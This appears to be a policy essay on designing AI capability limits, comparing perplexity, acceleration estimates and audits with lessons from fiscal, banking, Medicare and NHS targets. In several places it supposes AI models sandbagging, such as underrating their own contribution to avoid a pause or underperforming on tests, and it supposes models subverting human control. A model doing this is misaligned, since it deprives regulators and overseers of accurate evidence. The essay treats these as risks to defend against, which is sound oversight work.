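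A single mistake also has a larger effect in a small survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, that error moves the result by five percentage points. METR also criticised the survey's framing and its coarse answer options. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests. Its more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

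### Counting what AI contributes

Companies can count work instead of asking for opinions. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, according to company figures that Tom's Hardware describes as self-reported and unaudited. The typical engineer also merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

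An audit would make these numbers more reliable but no more informative about the pace of progress, because a 20-line change to a training method can matter more than 20,000 lines of routine software. Claude's share of the code also changes relatively little near 100 percent, even when the amount people write falls sharply. If Claude's share rose from 80 to 96 percent, it would increase by only a fifth, while the share written by people would fall by four-fifths, from 20 to 4 percent. Unless the rule defined authorship in some detail, a developer near a limit could lower Claude's share by having engineers retype or lightly edit its code and record it as their own.

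Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the research AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The company noted that its own models made the ratings. Models can rate far more work than people could, but updating the rating model may change the score even if the research stays the same. Anthropic could check for this by having the new model re-rate old projects. A model might also underrate its own contribution if it had learned that a high score would lead to a pause, so a regulator would want people to rate a random sample independently.

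The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to acceleration. If AI completed 26 percent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI led nothing but made every researcher twice as fast, the share would be zero even though research would go twice as fast. In METR's interviews, Anthropic staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, which suggests that the second case is closer to how the company works at present. They also saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more, which would make the share more informative. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate Anthropic's data on automation levels to predict that AI systems will be able to replace its researchers in late 2027, but this assumes that a trend with a very short history will continue through the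 hardest tasks.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes tracking several quantities instead of relying on one acceleration factor. These include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than labour, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. Auditors could calculate the capital share largely from a company's accounts, but prices would affect it. If a developer spends $60 million on computing for AI agents and $40 million on researchers, the capital share is 60 percent. If the price of computing then halves and the agents do the same work, the share falls to 43 percent.

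Records of researchers' time are harder to collect, but they could show whether people are still able to oversee the research. If AI agents produce ten times as much work and researchers still spend ten hours a week reviewing it, each piece gets a tenth as much review time as before. A regulator could act on that finding without first agreeing with the developer about how fast research would have gone without AI.

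## What fiscal, banking and health rules show

AI laws mostly use numbers to decide which developers have extra duties, and no developer has yet spent years under a binding limit. Governments, banks and hospitals have spent years under such limits, with both measured and estimated targets, and officials have sometimes replaced one kind of target with the other.

### Deficit rules and the output gap

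Government deficits grow in recessions, because tax revenue falls and more people claim benefits. A limit on the plain deficit would force cuts at the worst time. For years the European Union therefore relied partly on the *structural balance*, which is the budget balance a country would have if its economy were running at its normal level. Leaving out one-off items, it is

$$S = B - \varepsilon G$$

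where $B$ is the actual balance as a percentage of GDP and $G$ is the *output gap*, the percentage by which the economy is above or below its potential. The factor $\varepsilon$ is how much the budget improves when the gap rises by one point, roughly half a point in EU countries. Accountants can add up $B$, but potential output is a latent quantity.

In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2002) tested how well economists can estimate the output gap in real time. They applied eight standard methods to the American data available in each quarter from 1966 to 1997, and then to the data available in 2000. The table shows four of the methods.

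| Method | Typical size of the final gap (standard deviation) | Typical revision (root mean square) | Quarters in which the first estimate had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend with a break in 1973 | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 22% |
| Harvey-Clark model | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | 34% |
| Hodrick-Prescott filter | 1.7 points | 1.8 points | 41% |
| Kuttner model | 3.6 points | 4.0 points | 49% |

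The Kuttner model was about as accurate as a coin toss in showing policymakers whether the economy was above or below its potential. Professional judgement was also unreliable. Federal Reserve staff estimates of the output gap in the 1980s and early 1990s were typically revised by 2.8 points, which was more than the typical size of the gap itself, 2.4 points.

Corrections to the published data caused only a minority of the revisions. Orphanides and van Norden found that the main difficulty is estimating a trend at the end of a series, since only later data can show whether a fall in output was a temporary dip or the start of slower growth. More elaborate models that also used inflation were no more reliable, because they had more parameters that could be misestimated.

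The same errors carry over to any budget figure adjusted with the output gap. Suppose a country has a deficit of 2 percent of GDP and economists estimate its output gap at −3 percent. Its structural deficit is 0.5 percent, the limit that most EU countries accepted in a 2012 treaty. If economists later revise the gap to −1 percent, the structural deficit for that year becomes 1.5 percent, three times the limit. In hindsight the government broke the rule, even though it complied at the time and its budget hasn't changed. In a well-known real case, Ireland's structural position looked sound just before the 2008 crisis, but later estimates showed a large deficit.

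Economists can publish the uncertainty along with the estimate, but a wide range may not help in applying a limit. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* points out that a wrong central estimate can still be informative if the outcome falls within the expected range. For two of the models that Orphanides and van Norden tested, revisions stayed within the stated uncertainty, but the ranges included zero in virtually every quarter for three decades, so economists could almost never use them to distinguish a boom from a slump.

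In 2024 the EU changed its rules to judge yearly compliance by *net expenditure*. This is government spending without interest payments, EU-funded programmes, one-off items and the part of unemployment benefits due to the business cycle. Governments may spend more if they raise taxes. Most of the indicator comes from the accounts, but economists still have to estimate how much unemployment spending is cyclical and how much a tax change brings in compared with what the government would have collected anyway.

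The limit also depends on a third estimate. The European Commission uses projections of each country's debt, which depend on potential output, to work out how fast its spending may grow. But the Commission normally fixes this spending path for several years, so a later revision of the output gap doesn't turn a compliant year into a breach. It is too early to tell how governments will exploit the new rules.

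The most useful lesson for AI is probably that estimates are least reliable at the end of a series. A regulator cares most about the newest models, which have the fewest later results. The dispute over whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or has a steeper slope comes from the same problem, and METR's 55 percent revision of GPT-5's time horizon shows that AI estimates can be revised as much as economic ones. The fiscal evidence also shows that an estimate can fail as a target even when nobody games it.

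### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banking offers the closest comparison, because many large banks must now meet two capital requirements, one based on an estimated quantity and the other on a measured one. *Capital* is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

Basel I, a set of international rules agreed in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups and required the same capital for every loan in a group. Banks could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in each group. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks use their own statistical models instead. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and the higher the estimate, the more capital it needed. Supervisors had to approve each model, and they could do so only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years.

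*The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines the new approach in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted it, and these made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the estimates a bank reported set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. Many firms also borrowed from more than one bank, so the researchers could compare an estimate that set a capital requirement with one that didn't, for the same firm's default risk in the same year.

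The estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower where it set the capital requirement than where it did not. This reduced the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

| | Estimate set the capital requirement | Estimate had no effect on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default risk | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

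The interest rates suggest that banks knew the first group of loans was riskier. Behn and colleagues calculate that if actual default rates had replaced the estimates, these banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more. The gap was widest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. Each €100 of unsecured lending to them would have required €6.10 of capital instead of €1.90.

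Banks with little spare capital reported lower risks for the same firm than banks with plenty, and so did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The gap between requirements and losses was also larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. These patterns suggest that banks were deliberately optimistic. But they didn't lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new system, a change that supervisors would have noticed. The errors were concentrated in new loans, where a loan officer could leave out unfavourable impressions of a firm's management that no outsider would see.

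Part of the gap could have arisen without dishonesty. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a firm's default risk at 1, 2 and 3 percent, and the true risk is 2 percent. The bank with the lowest estimate can offer the cheapest loan and will probably be the one to make it, so the supervisor's records show 1 percent. This is regressional Goodhart again, and a capability limit would have the same effect.

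The approved models did better than those still awaiting approval on the usual test, which is how well a model separates firms that later default from firms that don't. But the approved models' estimates of default risk were too low overall. A regulator that checks only whether a capability index ranks AI models in the right order could likewise miss scores that are too low, and a limit depends on the level of the score as well as the order.

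The reform also helped the largest banks, the only ones that could afford the models, and they expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks. Behn and colleagues say three other studies have confirmed their findings in different settings.

### The leverage ratio and the last day of the quarter

After the 2008 crisis, regulators added a much cruder limit. The *leverage ratio* is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, whatever their risk, and it must be at least 3 percent. The calculation uses no default model, but banks still found a different way to game the limit.

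Banks have used *repos*, short-term loans secured on assets such as bonds, to report higher leverage ratios. A bank can let its repos expire just before its reporting date and take out new ones just after. Suppose a bank has €27 billion of capital and average exposures of €1,000 billion, for a ratio of 2.7 percent. If it shrinks its exposures to €870 billion for one day, it can report 3.1 percent. In practice, the ECB's *Closing the blinds on banks’ window dressing* (2024) found that quarter-end ratios differed from the quarterly average by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at several banks, and by 0.9 at one.

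In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Bassi, Behn and colleagues examined the daily transactions of 36 large euro-area banks from 2016 to 2021. The banks' repo volumes fell by about 12.5 percent before the end of a quarter and by up to 25 percent, or €132 billion, before the end of a year. The timing is good evidence that the banks were trying to lower the figures they reported. They began cutting two-week repos ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days, which is when new loans of each length would have started to appear in the report.

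Banks with low leverage ratios cut their repos much more than other banks did. Bassi and colleagues found no such difference between banks with high and low risk-weighted capital ratios, which repo cash doesn't affect. Banks seem to have used whichever method improved the ratio in question.

The practice also grew after disclosure began. According to BloombergQuint's *European Banks Exploit a Weakness to Cut $145 Billion in Trades*, European banks started publishing their leverage ratios in early 2015, and their year-end drop in borrowing from American money-market funds grew from $35 billion that year to $145 billion in 2017. The pattern was strongest in places that calculate the ratio from quarter-end figures. Some other places use daily averages, as Finadium notes, so a bank gains much less there by shrinking for a day.

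Regulators had a similar problem with the score that identifies the world's most systemically important banks, which need extra capital. Most of its inputs came from year-end accounts. The ECB reports that year-end scores could be up to 15 percent lower than scores calculated at other times of year. Between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks may have reduced their capital requirements by lowering their year-end scores, and three of them avoided being designated as systemically important. A seasonal fall doesn't prove gaming, since customers also trade less in late December. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, attribute about half of the year-end fall in one important input, the face value of privately traded derivatives, to the scoring system.

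An auditor who checked the accounts on the reporting date would have found nothing false, because the banks really were smaller that day. A simple remedy is to measure on more days. Large EU banks must now report quarterly averages and daily amounts for repos and similar transactions. The Basel Committee (2024), which sets international bank standards, proposed using averages for most inputs to the systemic-importance score. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed the same for some inputs to the American version of the score.

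The estimated capital requirement was harder to repair than the leverage ratio and probably more distorted. Reporting a leverage ratio of 3.1 percent instead of 2.7 overstates it by about 15 percent. The German banks' estimates put the capital required for the affected loans about 43 percent below the level implied by actual defaults. These figures cover different banks and years, so the comparison is rough. The leverage ratio is easier to verify than the estimated requirement, but it is a worse guide to risk because it requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan of the same size. Averaging cannot fix that weakness.

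AI developers could exploit reporting dates too. If a rule limited how many AI agents a company may use for research and inspectors counted them on the last day of each quarter, the company could switch some off that morning. Continuous logs would prevent this. For limits based on estimates, the German study suggests having the developer and a tester with no stake in the result score the same model, then checking whether the developer's scores are consistently lower.

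### Medicare and the adjustment that insurers learned to use

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers to cover some of its members. A flat payment per person would give insurers a reason to avoid sick people, so Medicare multiplies a base payment by a *risk score* that rises with the number and severity of the patient's recorded diagnoses. If the base payment is $10,000, the insurer receives $11,000 for a patient with a score of 1.1.

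Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that people in private plans get risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments. They looked at how the average score for a whole area changed as more people joined private plans, because a direct comparison of the two groups would be misleading if private plans had sicker members. For example, say 200 out of 1,000 people with an average score of 1.00 switch to a private plan. The average for all 1,000 stays the same if the plan has no effect on diagnosis, but rises to 1.02 if the plan's doctors record 10 percent more illness.

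UT News' *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) reports that the extra cost is per year and that scores are highest at insurers owned by physicians. That makes sense, since an insurer has more influence over what doctors write down when the doctors own it. Some of the extra diagnoses may be accurate, because a doctor who looks harder will find conditions that another doctor would have missed. An auditor who checks the patient's file will then find a real illness.

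Medicare now reduces all private plans' scores by at least 5.9 percent to correct for this. The reduction is about right for a plan that inflates its scores by 6 percent. A plan that inflates them by 16 percent still receives 9 percent too much. A plan that records diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does loses 5.9 percent, which gives it a reason to start upcoding. A uniform correction works badly when some people game a score more than others, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. Geruso advises giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate.

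Medicare had a good reason to adjust, but the adjustment created an opportunity for gaming. AI rules that use adjusted estimates could have the same problem. If a rule corrected training compute for better algorithms, a developer near the limit would want to document as few algorithmic improvements as possible. If it corrected test scores for evaluation awareness, developers would have an incentive to influence how aware their models appeared. Either correction might still be worth making, but a regulator should expect developers to put as much effort into gaming the correction factor as the original measure.

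### Waiting times and ambulances in England

In the early 2000s the British government set targets for English hospitals and ambulance services and put managers' jobs at risk if they missed them. Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and other targets limited how long patients could wait for treatment. These targets used plain counts, not model estimates. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and say it depended on the assumptions that the measured part of health care can stand for the whole and that errors and gaming don't matter.

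The National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting about 6,000 patients' records. Inspectors later found signs that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Under an eight-minute cut-off, a service has a strong reason to alter a recorded time of 8:05 but no reason to cut a 20-minute response to 15.

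But patients did get treated sooner. The LSE, where Bevan worked, quotes Nicholas Timmins's conclusion that English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". That alone would be weak evidence, because the hospitals that supplied the figures had reason to falsify them. A more convincing 2008 study by Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service without the same sanctions. It found that the English regime reduced long waits in both published and unpublished data.

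The government could not easily tell how much of a reported success to believe. In the BMJ article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood point out that a hospital that reports meeting its target may be doing well at everything, neglecting whatever nobody measures, meeting the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or misreporting. The reported figure is the same in all four cases. They also divide measures into "dials", such as waiting times, which are good enough to read directly, and "tin openers", such as death rates, which produce too many false alarms and false reassurances to be read that way. There are few dials, and much of the quality of care has no usable measure.

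Most AI capability scores seem better suited to prompting further questions than to measuring performance directly. The NHS evidence still gives some support for using plain counts as targets, because a target that people gamed produced part of the result the government wanted. However, patients cared about the quantity being measured in that case. Nobody cares about training compute or perplexity for its own sake, so a developer that improved only the number would have achieved nothing.

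### What people manipulated, and how outsiders found out

None of these studies measured the cost of manipulation directly. The third column below is a judgement based on what each method required.

| Target | How people moved the number | Probable cost to them | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' estimates of default risk | Optimistic estimates for new loans | Low, once supervisors had approved the model | Compared estimates of the same firm, then waited for defaults |
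| Leverage ratio | Shrinking for a few days | Some lost business at each reporting date | Examined daily transactions |
| Medicare risk scores | Recording more diagnoses | Doctors' and administrators' time | Compared areas as private plans grew |
| English waiting and ambulance times | Altering records and neglecting unmeasured patients | Low for managers unless caught; patients bore the harm | Audited and inspected the records |

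The measured targets were not consistently harder to manipulate than the estimated ones. Altering an ambulance time takes seconds. The larger difference was in the work needed to expose the manipulation. Auditors could compare a response time with the original call log, and daily data made the banks' window dressing obvious. For default risk and diagnoses, researchers needed large datasets and a chance difference in timing or geography that showed what the number would have been without the incentive. As with perplexity, how hard it is to shade a number undetected therefore depends partly on what an inspector can see.

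Investors can also penalize a company when they discover that it has shaded its figures. Owens and Wu found in *Window Dressing of Short-Term Borrowings* that American banks' share prices fell when regulatory filings revealed that the banks had cut their short-term borrowings at quarter-end by more than investors had expected. A publicly traded AI company might face a similar reaction if outsiders could detect that it had understated its models' capabilities, though investors might instead welcome the news that the models were better than reported.

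Several differences limit how far these results apply to AI. The first is that banks have many more cases against which to check their estimates. If banks predict that 1.8 percent of 50,000 loans will default, they expect 900 defaults. A total of 1,250 would be clear evidence that their estimates were biased and too low, even allowing for years in which many firms fail together. If an AI developer estimates a 1 percent chance of a serious accident for each of ten models, the chance of no accidents is 90 percent if the estimate is right and 82 percent if the true risk is twice as high, so the absence of accidents would hardly help to show which is the case.

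AI also changes faster than regulators have usually learned. The German data ended in 2012, and the study appeared in a journal ten years later. The Office of Financial Research's *Seasonality in Repo Markets Described in Latest Working Paper* (2015) shows that researchers had documented quarter-end shrinking in the American repo market by 2015, yet regulators were still proposing fixes for year-end window dressing in 2026. A limit on AI that took ten years to correct would outlast many generations of the models it covered. Developers do have one advantage over hospitals and banks, because they can keep an exact copy of an old model. Nobody can rerun the economy of 1975, but a regulator with access to the copy could test the model again when better methods arrived.

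The last difference is that an AI model may sandbag without its developer's knowledge, which has no parallel in these fields. Managers, doctors and bankers manipulated the numbers, and the loans, diagnoses and waiting lists played no part in it. Penalties and audits like those that could be aimed at a developer worked in these fields because the people who manipulated the numbers had something to lose.

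## Writing a limit that uses both kinds of measure

Amodei set out a plan for pacing AI development in two essays. In the first, in September, he proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability.

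The second essay, on 30 November, outlines American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the legislation's main elements. Companies would assess risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model, the government could block models that failed independent tests, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Greg Casar, a congressman who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, replied that slowing down is not enough.

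Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is the part closest to a pure count. Suppose a company takes 60 days to train each model and uses each one to help build the next. Anthropic's current 14-day wait would allow about 4.9 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about 2.4. The wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day rule, so somebody has to decide which research counts as safety work.

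In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress (IFP), propose a gentler consequence. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they favour preparations that would have few downsides if the danger never arrives. One bill they describe, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on internal models with a demonstrated ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, and judging whether a model can do so "materially" would take an estimate.

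Some critics doubt that anyone can measure the frontier. ChinaTalk attributes this view to Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects, though he prefers pacing to a pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, and the SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. This objection is strong against a treaty between rivals who won't admit inspectors, but weaker against a domestic law that puts inspectors inside the company. Those inspectors would still have to estimate the pace of progress.

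In October, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observed in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI publish metrics on the automation of their research but had proposed no values at which those metrics would trigger limits. That still seems true in December. OpenAI's proposal concerns perplexity, and Amodei's second essay leaves capability thresholds to an agency. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of overall progress, not for the share of work that Claude leads.

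Bodkin and colleagues would instead require the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it to an auditor without help from AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop. Auditors would need to check only a sample. If one in ten projects has staff who don't understand it, auditing 20 projects at random gives an 88 percent chance of finding at least one such project. An audit's result is still a judgement, but it bears directly on whether people can supervise the research.

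### Combining a trigger with an estimate

Suppose a rule sets one limit at a log-perplexity of 0.75, which a model crosses by scoring lower, and another at an AI-attributable acceleration of 2. The table shows what happens to a hypothetical developer when it has crossed only the perplexity limit and when it has crossed only the acceleration limit.

| Rule | Log-perplexity 0.74, acceleration 1.6 | Log-perplexity 0.78, acceleration 2.3 |
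|---|---|---|
| Stop if either limit is crossed | Stops | Stops |
| Stop only if both are crossed | Continues | Continues |
| Audit below 0.75, then stop if acceleration exceeds 2 | Audit, then continues | Continues without an audit |
| Audit below 0.80, then stop if acceleration exceeds 2 | Audit, then continues | Audit, then stops |

With the same two limits, a rule that audits first stops the same developers as a rule that requires both limits to be crossed, but it avoids estimating acceleration for developers far from the perplexity limit. To catch the developer with an acceleration of 2.3, the measured trigger has to come well before the level that would justify a stop. This is roughly how Heim and Koessler wanted governments to use compute.

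The choice also affects how often the rule misclassifies developers. Suppose each measure wrongly flags 10 percent of safe developers and misses 20 percent of dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent. An earlier perplexity trigger flags 40 percent of safe developers but misses only 5 percent of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Safe developers stopped | Dangerous developers missed |
|---|---|---|
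| Either limit | 19% | 4% |
| Both limits | 1% | 36% |
| Early trigger, then estimate | 4% | 24% |

The early trigger misses fewer dangerous developers, the more serious error, than a rule requiring both limits, but it means auditing 40 percent of safe developers. It still misses at least the 20 percent of dangerous developers that the estimate misses. If missing a dangerous developer is far worse than stopping a safe one, the either-limit rule is better. That rule's advantage shrinks if both measures tend to miss the same developers, for instance because a model underperforms on every test.

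A developer can evade a rule that applies only when both limits are passed by misreporting whichever number is easier to misreport, whereas under the either-limit rule it has to misreport every number that is past its limit. The audit rule has a similar weakness, because a developer that reports a perplexity just short of the trigger never has its acceleration examined. Audits on fixed dates, with a few at random, would reduce the benefit of doing that.

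The estimate also has to address the danger the trigger is meant to guard against. An acceleration of 1.6 doesn't show whether monitors can still follow a stronger base model's reasoning, so the developer at 0.74 should have to show that its monitors still work.

### Which end of the range counts

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that as a 95 percent probability range, choosing which figure to compare with a limit of 2 means deciding how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed breach.

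| Figure that must exceed the limit | Chance of a true breach needed for a stop | Implied view of mistakes | Result for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 2.5% | Missing a breach is 39 times as bad as a needless stop | Stops |
| Central estimate | 50% | Both are equally bad | Continues |
| Lower bound | 97.5% | A needless stop is 39 times as bad as missing a breach | Continues |

The 39 is 97.5 divided by 2.5. Legislators who think a missed breach is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability of a breach exceeds 10 percent, which means using the upper end of an 80 percent range.

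A rule based on the upper bound puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that its acceleration is probably below the limit. This gives the developer a reason to pay for better measurement. If its estimate is 1.7 plus or minus 0.4, the upper bound is 2.1, which exceeds a limit of 2. With four times as much independent data, the margin falls to about 0.2 and the developer is within the limit. A rule based on the lower bound puts the burden on the regulator and rewards imprecise measurement, because a developer with an estimate of 2.6 could avoid a stop as long as its margin of error stayed above 0.6. A rule based on the central estimate divides the burden evenly, but very small differences can decide the outcome, such as the gap between 2 and the 1.97 that Brinsa reports for one of Anthropic's indicators.

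The burden of proof also matters when the evidence is an argument. METR agreed with the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic would have had to write a better report before going ahead if the burden of proof were on the developer, but not if it were on the regulator. Putting the burden on the developer would have delayed a model that METR considered very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but also given Anthropic a stronger reason to do the analysis properly the first time.

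Placing the burden of proof on developers works badly when nobody can produce a useful estimate. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours, so a limit of 24 hours on the upper bound would have blocked the model even if its true horizon were well below 24 hours. The rule should specify in advance what happens when a test can't give an upper bound. It could treat the model as over the limit, or allow it with extra monitoring while testers build harder tasks.

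### Revising the number without surprising everyone

A rule can prevent some surprises by requiring every decision until a set date to use a named edition of the data and code. With a capability index like Epoch's, the regulator would freeze each benchmark's difficulty and slope and calculate only the new model's score, so a rival's test results could no longer change that score.

When a new edition comes out, the regulator can translate the limit by testing existing models on both editions. In METR's January 2026 revision, for example, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. Suppose the old limit was 150 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 11 percent of the way from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 in the old edition, and the same point in the new edition is about 224 minutes. Moving the limit there would keep GPT-5 under it and Opus 4.5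 over it.

Freezing an edition also preserves its mistakes. A rule that waited a year to fix METR's regularisation error would have restricted some models needlessly. The regulator could therefore correct clear calculation errors immediately and save changes of method for the set date. Developers would have a reason to describe every unfavourable choice of method as an error, so someone independent would need to decide which choices are errors. Because developers would know the date, they might also rush applications through before a less favourable edition takes effect. The regulator could remove that advantage by scoring models on both editions for a few months and acting on the stricter result.

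Whether to reopen an old decision depends on the direction of the error. If a correction shows that a developer was under the limit, the developer should be able to resume at once. If it shows that an approved model was over the limit, withdrawing the model could disrupt customers who did nothing wrong, but keeping it in use could leave a danger in place. A reasonable compromise is to apply small revisions only to the developer's next model and let large ones trigger a new test of a saved copy. Developers could then plan around small changes, and a serious error could still be addressed after approval.

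Issues in Science and Technology cites US Food and Drug Administration guidance as a precedent for planning revisions. Under the guidance, AI medical devices come with a plan that specifies future modifications and how to validate them. A capability limit would need a similar plan for changes to the test rather than to the product.

### Who holds the test and who can publish the result

Measuring perplexity requires running the base model on the test text, and the owner of each wants to keep it secret. If the tester sends the text to the developer, the developer's staff can study it, while sending the model to the tester gives thieves another place to steal it from. An evaluator could instead run the test inside the company, preferably on hardware that neither side controls alone, and take out only the score.

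Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access, on different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to its systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

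OpenAI began with a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (pilot) | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
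|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | One from each organisation | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | No company veto on findings | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports covering methods, conclusions and limitations |
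| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Only confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to providing the employee-like access that both companies promised in September. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge, though it may satisfy the White House accord that OpenAI cites. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR's access at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR sets its own priorities within that run.

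Neither arrangement was designed to enforce a numerical limit. OpenAI will let METR generate text from checkpoints, but a perplexity test needs the probabilities that the checkpoints assign to a text the evaluator supplies. Without access to Anthropic's model architecture, METR may be unable to check training compute from the number of parameters, though it could use hardware logs. A law would have to list the access that each measurement requires. It should also cover models during training, since Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

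In its report on Anthropic, METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, but not what that evidence was. A regulator could see the full version, and the public could see the score, its range, the edition used and a description of each redaction. That would protect trade secrets, but outsiders would have to trust the regulator's interpretation of the evidence.

The evaluators' independence is a separate problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Clubic reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A public agency could choose them instead, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the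 AI video company Argil, objects that the officials who run the agency would then be a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Appointing evaluators from several organisations and requiring written reasons for each decision would reduce that risk but would also slow decisions.

### Keeping tests secret and replacing them

Under a limit on perplexity, a developer that knew the test text could keep similar material out of pretraining or make its model predict that text badly. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* lists secrecy and randomisation among defences against gaming. Suppose a regulator has 20 texts of equal length and draws four at random after the developer has submitted its model. If the developer had found out five of the 20 and could raise its model's loss by 0.08 on each, the expected average loss on the four texts would rise by only 0.02.

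The case for openness is that keeping a test secret hides its mistakes as well as its answers. If a regulator stops a developer because of a test result, the developer should be able to check the test for flaws, as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-bench Verified. Security engineers also distrust "security by obscurity", protection that works only while attackers don't know how a system is designed. If a capability limit fails as soon as a developer learns how the regulator calculates the score, one employee who moves from the regulator to an AI company could make the limit useless.

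The regulator could partly accommodate both arguments by publishing its code, scoring rules and method for choosing texts, but keeping each text secret until after its last use. Outsiders could then find faults in the method immediately and faults in the texts later. The delay would harm a developer stopped by a flawed text, so an independent reviewer should be able to examine the text during an appeal.

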